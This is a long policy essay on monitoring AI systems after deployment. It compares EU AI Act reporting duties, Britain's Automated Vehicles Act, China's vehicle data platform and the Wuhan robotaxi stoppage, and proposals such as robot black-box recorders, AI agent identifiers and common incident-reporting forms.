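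Law firms describe the rules for utilities differently. Freshfields explains that if another EU law already imposes equivalent duties, the AI Act requires reports only on fundamental rights. DLA Piper expects operators of energy grids and transport networks to face several reporting duties at once. Under Article 73, the exemption depends on the AI provider's other duties, which may differ from the utility's. For example, a water utility may have to report a failure under cybersecurity law while its AI provider has no such duty. The utility would then report the failure, and the provider would separately report the AI's part in it. The provider's report would be worth the extra paperwork because it would add information that US electricity forms don't collect.

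Most of the Act has never applied to vehicles. The European Union expects to eventually add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 to its laws for vehicles, aircraft and similar products. Those requirements include automatic logging but not the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 26, 72 and 73, so vehicle law needs its own system for monitoring automated cars.

### Approving a car that no laboratory can fully test

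A carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new model in the EU, and the approval covers every car of that type. This works well for brakes because an engineer can measure one car's stopping distance on a test track and expect the next car to perform almost identically.

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's first approval rules for automated driving systems, and argues that these systems are harder to certify. Jenna Burrell had earlier given three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm works: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the training to understand it, or it is too complex for human reasoning. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when a car meets other people and vehicles in an open environment. Waymo's school-bus fault emerged in this way.

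The number of possible situations is also far too large for a test track. Suppose a traffic scene has ten features, such as the weather, the light and a cyclist's position, and each can take five values. That gives

5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million scenes.

Testing every scene for one minute each would take almost 19 years of non-stop driving. A computer can simulate the scenes much faster, but simulated cyclists can behave only in ways the programmers have allowed for.

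Eriksson identifies three changes in how European regulators oversee automated driving systems. They approve a system only for defined conditions, such as certain roads or weather. They test how the whole car behaves in chosen scenarios instead of examining how each component works. They also rely more on road tests and on surveillance after sale. Testing therefore continues after approval. The authority accepts some uncertainty when it approves a car, then uses evidence from the road to reconsider the approved conditions.

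Eriksson describes the result as a real-world experiment in a "continuously extended laboratory", with the public as its subjects. Approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are in use.

The description is accurate but does not by itself show that the policy is wrong. Drug regulators also approve medicines before anyone can know about side effects that affect one patient in 50,000. Waiting for certainty about automated cars would leave people exposed to crashes caused by human drivers, some of them fatal.

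The charge is more convincing when it concerns the terms of the experiment. Patients in a drug trial give consent, and an independent board can often stop the trial if too many are harmed, but pedestrians have neither protection. Nobody could ask every pedestrian for consent, but regulators could announce in advance the rate of collisions or near misses at which they would suspend an approval, and they could publish the data that manufacturers send them.

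### Does the Act depend too much on paperwork before sale?

In a related criticism, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act tacitly treats an AI system as a bounded product whose risks stay fairly stable after release and whose makers and users have clear roles. The Act therefore relies heavily on assessments before sale, supported by standards that industry helps to write. But an AI agent can choose new tools and actions long after that assessment. They think occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents and intervene when necessary.

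The Act's high-risk duties will also not apply to many agents. In the invented example of a landlord's agent that sent a locksmith to the wrong flat, the agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its provider would not need an Article 72 plan, even if the agent made the same mistake every week.

For systems that count as high-risk, the criticism is only partly right. Article 72 requires monitoring for as long as the system is in use, but the provider writes the monitoring plan, collects the data and judges whether the system still complies. The authority learns mostly about serious harm unless it asks for more, so it may not know when to use its strong powers to investigate.

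The Commission is trying to make the duties more precise. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that introduced the draft guidance on incident reports, lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims. The guidance was due in August 2025, but the draft came out that September, and the Commission had still not published a final version by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

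The omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory template for Article 72 monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisations, which is reasonable, since a toy maker and a hospital supplier need different plans. But if every company chooses its own measures, an authority will find it hard to tell which of two similar robots fails more often. A short compulsory core, such as operating hours, software versions and the number of emergency stops, would still have left providers plenty of room to adapt their plans.

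### The case for lighter duties

The European Union said it needed the delay mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. Without standards, a company can't be sure how accurate or robust its system has to be, and it may pay for an assessment that it later has to repeat, which small companies can least afford. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC thought the changes weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted further simplification.

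The lack of technical standards is a persuasive reason to delay design requirements but a much weaker reason to delay incident reporting. A manufacturer can tell that its press has crushed someone's hand without a technical standard. NHTSA began collecting crash reports without first agreeing on how well an automated car must drive. EU lawmakers could have introduced a basic reporting duty in 2026 and postponed the rest, which would also have given authorities two years of data to help them write better standards.

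### Are the national authorities ready?

The Act gave EU countries until August 2, 2025 to name two kinds of authorities to enforce it. Market surveillance authorities supervise products on sale, and notifying authorities approve the bodies that assess products. By June 17, 2026, only nine of the 27 countries had named both, according to the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had taken some steps, such as proposing a law, and six had named neither. The European Commission can take legal action against countries that miss the deadline.

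By contrast, the law firm CMS concludes in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that countries did send in their lists. The two counts probably measure different things, because a government can list its existing product inspectors before parliament has passed the law that gives them their new role. Euronews reported that Ireland, which considered itself one of the few countries ready, had named some 15 authorities by September 2025.

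Having many authorities makes sense if each knows its own products. A machinery inspector understands presses better than a general AI office would. But 2,000 authorities can't all hire engineers who can examine a neural network, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the expertise and money needed to oversee agents. Countries could share a smaller group of specialists to help whichever inspector receives a difficult case.

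The EU's AI Office would be an obvious place for such a group. The omnibus gave the office new powers to inspect companies, obtain data and impose fines, and called for it to have adequate resources. The omnibus also put the office in charge of many AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, but left out AI in regulated products, including medical devices and machinery. If a humanoid robot running such a model injured a worker, the case would go to a national authority, which might have nobody who could examine the model.

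## Vehicle monitoring in Britain and China

Britain and China both want officials to see more of what automated vehicles do than crash reports show. A British law will let regulators demand information from the company responsible for a vehicle and act on traffic offences that hurt nobody, but most of the British system has yet to start. China already collects data continuously from millions of electric cars. An incident in Wuhan publicly tested China's system in March 2026, when about 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic.

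### The standard a British car must meet

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself in England, Wales or Scotland. The vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" in the places and conditions named in the authorisation. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall.

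This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, with whom Waymo compares its cars. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, and drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for 30% of the crashes but only 5% of the miles. Everyone else then has

3 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 2.2 crashes per million miles.

An automated car with 2.5 crashes per million miles would beat the average driver but fail the British test. Crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from careless ones, so regulators will have to estimate the benchmark or judge how a car handles particular situations. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government has drafted ten principles and that consultation on them closed on September 9, 2026. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the final version.

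### Who answers for the car

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal while it is authorised. If the vehicle can drive with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company may hold both roles. A person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but they become responsible again if they ignore a request to take over.

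Under the Act, a car commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, for a human driver. Running a red light without hitting anyone counts, although the US crash-reporting order would not cover it. After a single infraction, the government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent. If officials only suspect an infraction, they can suspend the authorisation while they investigate. California used a similar power to take Waymo off its freeways, but the British power would apply nationwide.

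### Demands for information, and penalties

British government regulations can require companies to collect data as well as share them. This avoids a gap in the US system, under which a carmaker that never collects crash data has little to report. British officials will be able to demand documents, summon a company's staff for interview and search its premises with a warrant. They can also require police forces, local councils and Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, to report incidents, so they needn't rely only on what the company tells them.

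A company that gives false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, commits a crime unless it can prove that it took all reasonable care. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The person the company nominated as responsible for the information can also be prosecuted.

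For less serious failures, the government can issue three kinds of notice. A compliance notice orders the company to correct a problem. A redress notice orders it to make up for loss, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users. A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine, but the government has not yet set a maximum. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) asks whether the limit should depend on turnover, and lists fixed amounts up to and above £25 million.

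The department wants regulators to try advice, warnings and discussion before any formal sanction. That makes sense for a car that stopped once on a pedestrian crossing, but it would have worked badly for Waymo's school-bus fault, because the cars kept driving near schools in the meantime.

Two existing agencies will probably do most of this work. The Vehicle Certification Agency will approve and authorise vehicles, and it will probably share the continuing checks with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. The department expects companies to report infractions regularly and operators of driverless cars to report incidents. One of its examples is a passenger seriously hurt in a fall inside a bus, which the US order can miss. Regulations still have to set the reporting deadlines. The transport secretary must also publish a yearly report on how automated vehicles perform.

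### Investigators who don't assign blame

Britain already has separate bodies that investigate air, rail and marine accidents to find out why they happened rather than to assign blame. The Act creates inspectors who will do the same for automated vehicles. They can investigate any event that could have caused damage, including a near miss. They can make a company hand over data, forbid anyone to disturb evidence, require the police to share what they have, and interview witnesses before the police do.

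The main argument for this approach is that people explain their mistakes more freely to someone who isn't trying to punish them. When a Waymo passed a school bus on a remote agent's advice, the agent was the best source on what the screen had shown and how rushed the decision was. An agent who fears prosecution might withhold that information.

How well the Act protects witnesses depends on regulations the government has yet to write, including rules on whether courts may use the inspectors' material. The inspectors' independence is also uncertain. They will be civil servants appointed by the transport secretary, who also authorises the vehicles, and they may sometimes have to conclude that an authorisation was a mistake. The department promises them investigatory independence, but their recommendations won't be binding.

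They will also need unusual skills. *In use monitoring of AVs Post incident investigation*, from the British transport research company TRL, proposes teams that combine collision investigators with people who understand data from automated vehicles. It also proposes that, as the number of vehicles grows, these teams spend more time looking for themes across many incidents. That would help them find software faults, which may look trivial in any one case.

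### What applies in late 2026

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wider offence of tampering, now covering self-driving equipment and its software | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since May 15, 2026, except for the civil sanctions |
| Limits on marketing terms | Take effect on January 7, 2027 |
| Authorisation, company duties, continuing checks and sanctions | Not yet in force |
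| No-blame inspectors | Not yet in force |

The permit date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, and the marketing date from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

Until then, permits are the main control on driverless taxis. The government grants them, but it needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, which in London is TfL. If TfL doesn't answer a request within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, that legally counts as consent. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but had given no date for it by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

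The committee wasn't convinced that safety results from US cities would carry over to London's complex streets. It wants TfL to insist on clear data-sharing plans, and the Act already allows permits to include such conditions. It also wants the government to give TfL the power to license these services itself.

No company had used the permits by early September. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the first service, which uses Wayve's technology and Uber's app, runs under ordinary private-hire rules, which require a human driver. Britain therefore has no results yet by which to judge its system.

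### The case for watching systems as they run

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue generally for closer monitoring. Regulators mostly review failures after they happen, using information from the company they regulate. This works poorly for autonomous systems because their actions are hard to predict and hard to explain afterward. Reviewers should therefore be able to read logs and test results while a system is running, and may need the authority to suspend it.

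They also describe a perverse incentive for companies to monitor their systems less, so that they can plead ignorance instead of creating evidence that they knew about a problem. Britain's power to require data collection is a good answer to this, provided the regulations specify which data.

They also argue that some failures are not visible to any single company. If several companies rely on the same cloud service or model, a change to it can affect all of them at once. Two taxi companies might each record a few odd stops one morning and dismiss them, while a regulator who received both companies' data could notice that the stops began in the same minute.

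Reed and colleagues study online platforms, data protection, financial services and the EU AI Act, and mention vehicles only in passing. They don't show that real-time oversight has prevented harm in any of these fields. They also concede that the necessary expertise is scarce and that such oversight is practical only with automation, which would leave regulators relying on AI to supervise AI.

### What cars in China send to the state

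China has practised a form of vehicle monitoring since the 2010s. A 2017 regulation from its industry ministry requires makers of electric and other "new energy" vehicles to monitor the safety of every vehicle they sell and to connect their monitoring systems to local and national public platforms. Each vehicle sends data to its manufacturer, which passes it to these platforms. The national standard GB/T 32960 specifies what the data must contain. Separate rules from 2021 cover automated vehicles in road tests and demonstrations.

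| Vehicles | Sent continuously | Extra data around a fault or accident |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (2016 version of the standard) | Position, speed, mileage, gear, battery voltage, current, charge and temperature, and alarms, at least every 30 seconds | After the most serious alarms, readings for every second from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, also sent to the platform |
| Automated vehicles in tests and demonstrations (2021 rules) | The vehicle's identity, whether the automation is driving, position, speed and direction, in real time | At least the last 90 seconds of what the car sensed, video from outside and inside, remote commands and faults, stored for a year |

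The stored recordings in the right-hand column are more useful for explaining a crash. The continuous data can show that a car braked at a junction, but only the stored recording can show whether a child was in front of it. Cities add their own rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, for example, also requires data from the last 90 seconds before an accident or fault, including video, to be kept, but only for 30 days. Since January 2026, a mandatory national standard has also required data recorders in newly approved models with automated driving.

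The Beijing Institute of Technology, which runs the national platform for electric vehicles, counted about 6.7 million connected vehicles at the end of 2021. The number is probably several times higher now, since China had more than 31 million new energy vehicles on its roads by the end of 2024. If 30 million cars each drove for an hour a day and reported every 30 seconds, the platform would receive 3.6 billion messages a day.

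Manufacturers, the institute and government bodies can see the data, but the public can't. The standard was also written with batteries and motors in mind. Its fields don't show whether software was driving the car or what the software had detected.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan. On March 31, 2026, its cars began stopping in the road. The traffic police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu reports that at least 100 cars stopped, some of them on elevated roads.

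Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, gives a slightly lower figure of 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions. Police said nobody was hurt. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them, because neither the emergency button nor the screen phone had brought help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that customer service answered another passenger within seconds, blamed a network fault and let the passenger get out.

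The police initially attributed the stoppage to a system failure. Ifeng reported that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud and stopped where they were, as their safety strategy required. This account fits what the second passenger was told, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its corrections by early September.

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed the next day that the whole Wuhan service was suspended. On April 2, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the national authorities stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July. In August, the cars returned to a few outer districts with lighter traffic. Meanwhile, officials had finished drafting a mandatory national standard that requires automated cars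 to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff.

The response was firm, and the draft standard directly addresses the suspected weakness. But the police learned of the stoppage from phone calls, and neither the authorities nor Baidu has said whether any public platform detected it or helped to explain it.

The platform may have received little data that evening if the cars had lost their connection, since data meant for the state normally travel through the manufacturer's system. Cars can store readings and send them later, which helps an investigation but is too late to help stranded passengers. A simple program could still raise an alarm when dozens of cars from one fleet stop sending data on main roads within a few minutes. It would need only the cars' last known positions, which the police could have used to decide where to look.

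### The same failure in London

Baidu began testing cars on London's roads with Uber and Freenow in July 2026 and plans to carry the public in 2027, according to FintecDaily. Suppose 100 of its cars stopped on London's main roads in 2028, with the British Act fully in force.

British officials would probably also learn of it from phone calls, because the Act doesn't require a continuous stream of data, but they would have more powers afterward. The licensed operator would have had a duty to detect the stoppage and respond. Stopping in a live traffic lane could count as an infraction, so the government could suspend the cars' authorisation that night and issue a redress notice to make the company compensate delayed drivers. Inspectors could demand the records of the lost connection.

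Londoners might still wait a long time for an explanation. The Act requires inspectors to report their findings to the transport secretary, but leaves it to regulations whether and when the public can read them. The department does intend to publish reports.

### What continuous reporting costs

Collecting data is cheap compared with understanding them. Suppose a platform watches 30 million electric cars, and on an average day eight of their batteries are about to catch fire. A warning program catches seven of the eight but also flags one healthy car in 100,000. That produces 300 false alarms for seven real ones. If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each, the work takes

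307 × 0.25 ≈ 77 hours a day,

or nearly ten people working eight-hour shifts, weekends included, about three times as many as NHTSA needs to screen US crash reports.

Battery fires are easy to monitor for because heat and voltage are direct signs of danger. Bad driving is much harder to recognise from speed and position. A robotaxi may brake sharply to avoid a cyclist, or because it detected one that wasn't there. An analyst can't tell which without the video, and the video normally stays in the car.

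A car that reports its position every 30 seconds also reveals where its owner sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor. The messages carry the vehicle's identification number, which the state can match to a registered owner. Removing the number would protect the owner's privacy less than it seems. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them.

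The Associated Press reported in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers were sending such data to Chinese government-backed centres, generally without the car owners' knowledge. Officials said they used the data for public safety, planning and preventing subsidy fraud. Jochem Heizmann, then head of Volkswagen in China, told the AP he couldn't guarantee that the government would not use the data for surveillance. China's 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or security agencies need data to investigate crimes or protect national security. The 2017 regulation forbids manufacturers to monitor anything unrelated to a vehicle's safe operation, but this does little to protect drivers when position counts as safety data.

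Monitoring a robotaxi fleet intrudes less on privacy than monitoring private cars, because the car's route belongs to the company and the state doesn't need to know who is inside. This doesn't hold for in-car video. A government could reasonably demand continuous data from commercial fleets but require private cars to send only a short message after a crash.

Companies object to sharing continuous fleet data because it would reveal even more to competitors than the crash records that Tesla wanted to keep secret, including where a service is expanding. The British Act makes it a crime to pass on, without legal authority, information obtained under its main data-sharing powers, unless the company consents or the person sharing it reasonably believes that doing so is lawful. This should make companies more willing to share, but it could also leave passengers knowing almost nothing about a fleet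 that the government knows a lot about.

Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Baidu also reports more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres, enough for a serious comparison of injury crashes. Chinese authorities may well have the data to test Li's claim, but outsiders can't test it because China has no public file of crash reports like NHTSA's.

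### The missing evidence of benefit

China's platform has so far been most clearly useful for administration. Its mileage data helped officials check that subsidised vehicles were being driven, after some manufacturers had claimed money for cars that barely existed. The platform may also have prevented battery fires, since it collects the readings needed for that. But nobody appears to have published a study showing that it reduced crashes or helped officials find driving faults sooner.

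Such a study would be hard to do well. Nearly all new electric cars in China are connected, so there is no similar unmonitored group for comparison, and batteries have improved over the same years. It would be simpler to record who first noticed each serious fault and how long that took. If the platform detected 40 of the next 100 faults before the manufacturer or the public did, that would be strong evidence that it was worth the cost. If it detected only two first, the government could collect far less data.

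The transport secretary's yearly report has to assess whether automated vehicles meet the safety principles, but the Act doesn't require it to cover how regulators learned of each problem. Britain could make this part of the report from the start.

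## Proposals for shared records, identifiers and independent investigators

China's vehicle platform sends data to officials continuously, and Britain's law will let British officials demand it. For most other AI systems, the company that runs the machine or software still holds nearly all the evidence. Researchers and officials have proposed four ways to change this: governments could link data on AI use with data on harm, manufacturers could fit recorders to robots, AI agents could carry identifiers, and people who see failures could report them to independent investigators.

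### Linking use to harm

A government needs three kinds of information to know whether an AI system is dangerous, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024). Companies that host AI models know which applications use them, and application developers know what people do with the applications. Evidence of incidents and wider effects comes from reports, surveys and economic statistics. Each kind of information is much more useful when combined with the others.

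In an invented example, three apps that use the same company's language model give lift engineers step-by-step repair instructions. In May, apps A and B switch to a new version of the model, while C keeps the old one. Over the next two months, lifts move during repairs and injure 12 engineers who are following the instructions.

| App | Model version | Repairs | Injuries | Injuries per 100,000 repairs |
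|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | 50,000 | 5 | 10 |
| B | New | 60,000 | 6 | 10 |
| C | Old | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

The makers of A and B would each see a handful of accidents in a dangerous trade. Dividing injuries by repairs gives an injury rate ten times as high with A and B as with C, and the hosting data show that A and B share a new model version. If the version made no difference, there would be about a 0.5% chance that at least 11 of the 12 injuries involved it. This would justify asking the company to restore the old version while engineers check the instructions, though it doesn't prove that the model is at fault, since A and B might serve older lifts.

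Parts of such a system exist. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, an arrangement that Stein and colleagues suggest as a model. British law also lets the office compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues give no example of a government that has joined all three kinds of data for AI.

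The proposals also don't estimate the cost. Governments would need staff to request and analyse the data, though they could start cheaply by collecting published reports of harm. Companies have commercial reasons to object, because competitors can use figures on use by industry or region to decide where to expand. People who type personal details into an AI system may object to officials reading the logs. Some measures could also backfire. If a government publishes how many accounts each company closes for misuse, a company can improve its figures by doing less to detect misuse.

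Stein and colleagues focus on language-based systems, though they think most of their recommendations apply to other AI too. Physical machines would need different usage data. A robot that runs its model on board sends no requests for a host to count, and none of the paper's suggested data points covers operating hours. Manufacturers would have to supply those hours, along with the software version, before anyone could build a robot version of the table above.

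### A flight recorder for robots

Linked statistics could show that one type of robot injures people unusually often, but investigators would still need a record from the machine to explain a particular injury. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, researchers in Bristol and Oxford, proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would store the robot's internal reasoning in the moments before an accident, along with its other data.

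*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a technical standard for robots that interact with people. The table compares the draft with what an outsider would need to reconstruct a decision.

| What the record must hold | What it would help settle | Status in the 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| The time, on the recorder's clock and the robot's | The order of events | Required |
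| What the robot sensed | Whether a child was in view | Optional |
| The decision and the reason for it | What the software was trying to do | Optional |
| The movement ordered and the movement made | Whether the software or a motor failed | Optional |
| What people told the robot to do | Whether it followed an instruction | Optional, as text or sound |
| Software and model versions | Whether an update caused the fault | Robot version optional, no separate field for the AI model |
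| The manufacturer and a responsible person | Whom to ask | Required |

A robot could comply with this draft while recording little more than the time. Optional fields make sense for a simple robot without a camera, but the standard could require a field whenever the robot has the relevant part.

The field for reasons suits a robot that follows written rules, because its software can log which rule it applied. A general model may output no reason, or a plausible one that doesn't match its calculations. Investigators would then need the exact inputs and model version to rerun the decision. They could also change one thing at a time, such as removing a shadow from the image, to see whether the robot would still have moved.

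The draft protects the record partly by letting data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. A checksum, a short code calculated from each record, reveals accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, and someone who deliberately edits a record could calculate a new one. The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits.

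A chain of cryptographic fingerprints would give better protection. The recorder would calculate the fingerprint of record i as

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if anyone alters its input. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing one record changes every later fingerprint. A manufacturer with full access could still rebuild the whole chain. To prevent this, the recorder could send its latest fingerprint to a regulator or insurer every hour. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about what the robot had filmed, but it would expose any later change to the records it covered.

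Records also have to last until someone asks for them. Under the draft, the recorder overwrites its oldest records when it runs out of space. If a robot saves ten records a second, each with a 100-kilobyte picture, a 64-gigabyte recorder fills up in

64,000,000 ÷ (10 × 100) = 64,000 seconds,

or about 18 hours. A family that reported a fall two days later would be too late if the robot had kept running. The recorder should therefore lock the records around any fall, hard contact or emergency stop.

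Aircraft have carried data recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. Road vehicles have had a technical standard for recorders since 2004. The 2022 draft standard for social robots is only a proposal, so manufacturers can ignore it.

Storage is cheap, but fitting, certifying and maintaining the recorders would cost more. Manufacturers may worry that the records will be used against them in court, and families may not want a device that is always recording in their living room. The recorder could keep its data encrypted on the robot and release it only after an injury or with the owner's permission.

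### Identifiers for AI agents

A recorder is of little use to someone who doesn't know whose system caused the harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures for AI agents: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what the agent received and did. A follow-up, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), proposes giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, linked to information such as its safety tests and past incidents.

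In the invented example, a landlord's AI agent mistakenly paid a locksmith to drill out the lock of flat 21. If the locksmith's booking had carried the agent's identifier, the tenant could have sent it to the company running the agent. The company would have found the mistake in the matching log and could then have warned the landlord, corrected the agent or shut it down.

The tenant wouldn't need to see the landlord's name or messages. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement to a car's number plate, which links the car to a person through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep a record of who owns the agent and disclose it only to someone with a good reason, such as a legal claim.

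The identifier has to lead to whoever deployed the agent, not just to the maker of its model. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which a version of Claude appears in the logs, and warns against assuming that Anthropic gave the instructions. The paper compares tracing agents to rules requiring banks to know who their customers are.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could have learned of the tip that night if the website had automatically notified the provider whenever an agent submitted a form. An identifier would have been less useful, because it wouldn't have made anyone read a tip marked as spam.

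Some agents will carry no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing them with a "canary", a distinctive marker that an agent takes in during an interaction. If the agent's provider finds the marker in its records, it can match the agent to a customer's account. This works only if the provider still has the records. Some business customers want providers to keep no logs, and one Google arrangement described in 2024 kept logs for only 72 hours. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offered only a rolling window of recent logs and no searchable history.

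Longer logs reduce privacy. A personal agent's activity can reveal where its owner shops, whom they contact and what worries them. As with car location data, removing the owner's name may not hide who they are. Governments could demand the records, and businesses could use identifiers to rank customers or refuse them service. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers.

People who intend harm have the most reason to avoid identifiers, and people who run agents on their own computers may have no company to issue them one. Identifiers will therefore work best for accidents caused by ordinary users, as in the locksmith case. Someone could also misuse another person's identifier, so investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

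Linked safety certificates can also mislead people. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than other sites.

Because of these risks, the 2024 paper on identifiers recommends only limited trials, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Services could restrict agents without identifiers instead of excluding them. For people who run their own agents, the paper suggests something like Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues the security certificates websites need. None of the three papers estimates what the full system would cost, but companies would have to pay for issuing identifiers, storing logs and answering complaints.

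Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should be permanent or last for a single task. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests dividing the work. Model developers would vouch for the model and announce major changes, agent developers would issue credentials showing who authorised the agent and for what, and cloud platforms would stop stolen credentials from working elsewhere.

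### A common form for incidents

Tracing the responsible company helps one victim, but organisations also have to compare incidents to prevent the same failure elsewhere. This is hard when a hospital, a carmaker and a power company fill in different forms. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a shared form for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29.

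Only seven of the form's questions are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The question about the AI system's role would fill a gap in the US forms for blackouts and workplace injuries. Its possible answers include "failure to act", which would fit a safety camera that doesn't stop a press. The form also covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, so people can use it to report failures that injured nobody.

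The form makes the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the company behind it optional. This makes it easier to fill in for a passer-by who saw a robot fall and doesn't know its model. But if many reports omit the version, nobody can tell whether the same update caused 20 falls in five countries. The form could require manufacturers and operators to give these details and leave them optional for everyone else. It also records exposure only in broad terms, such as "pilot project" or "widespread deployment", which are too vague to calculate a rate.

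The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* page lists its shared reporting form as non-binding, and countries can adapt the form to their own laws. The OECD planned to test it by letting people submit reports to its AI Incidents Monitor, which relied on news stories at the time. Using the form would cost little, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report, and many people wouldn't think of telling a government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European survey in which consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. A scheme for home robots should therefore also collect reports from retailers.

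### Why pilots report their own mistakes

People who work in aviation can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. They send the reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

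Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US industries to see what might work for general-purpose AI.

| What helped in aviation | Position for AI |
|---|---|
| A body that can't punish anyone receives the reports | Bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary system at NIST |
| NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA mostly can't use the reports for enforcement | AI workers and companies would need similar guarantees |
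| The FAA involved the industry early in the design | Competing developers are reluctant to share technical data |
| Reports come from one industry | Harm can occur in almost any industry |
| Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes | AI developers have almost no unions |

Having a neutral body receive reports isn't enough by itself to get companies to join. NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. That count may understate the scheme's reach if the largest companies joined.

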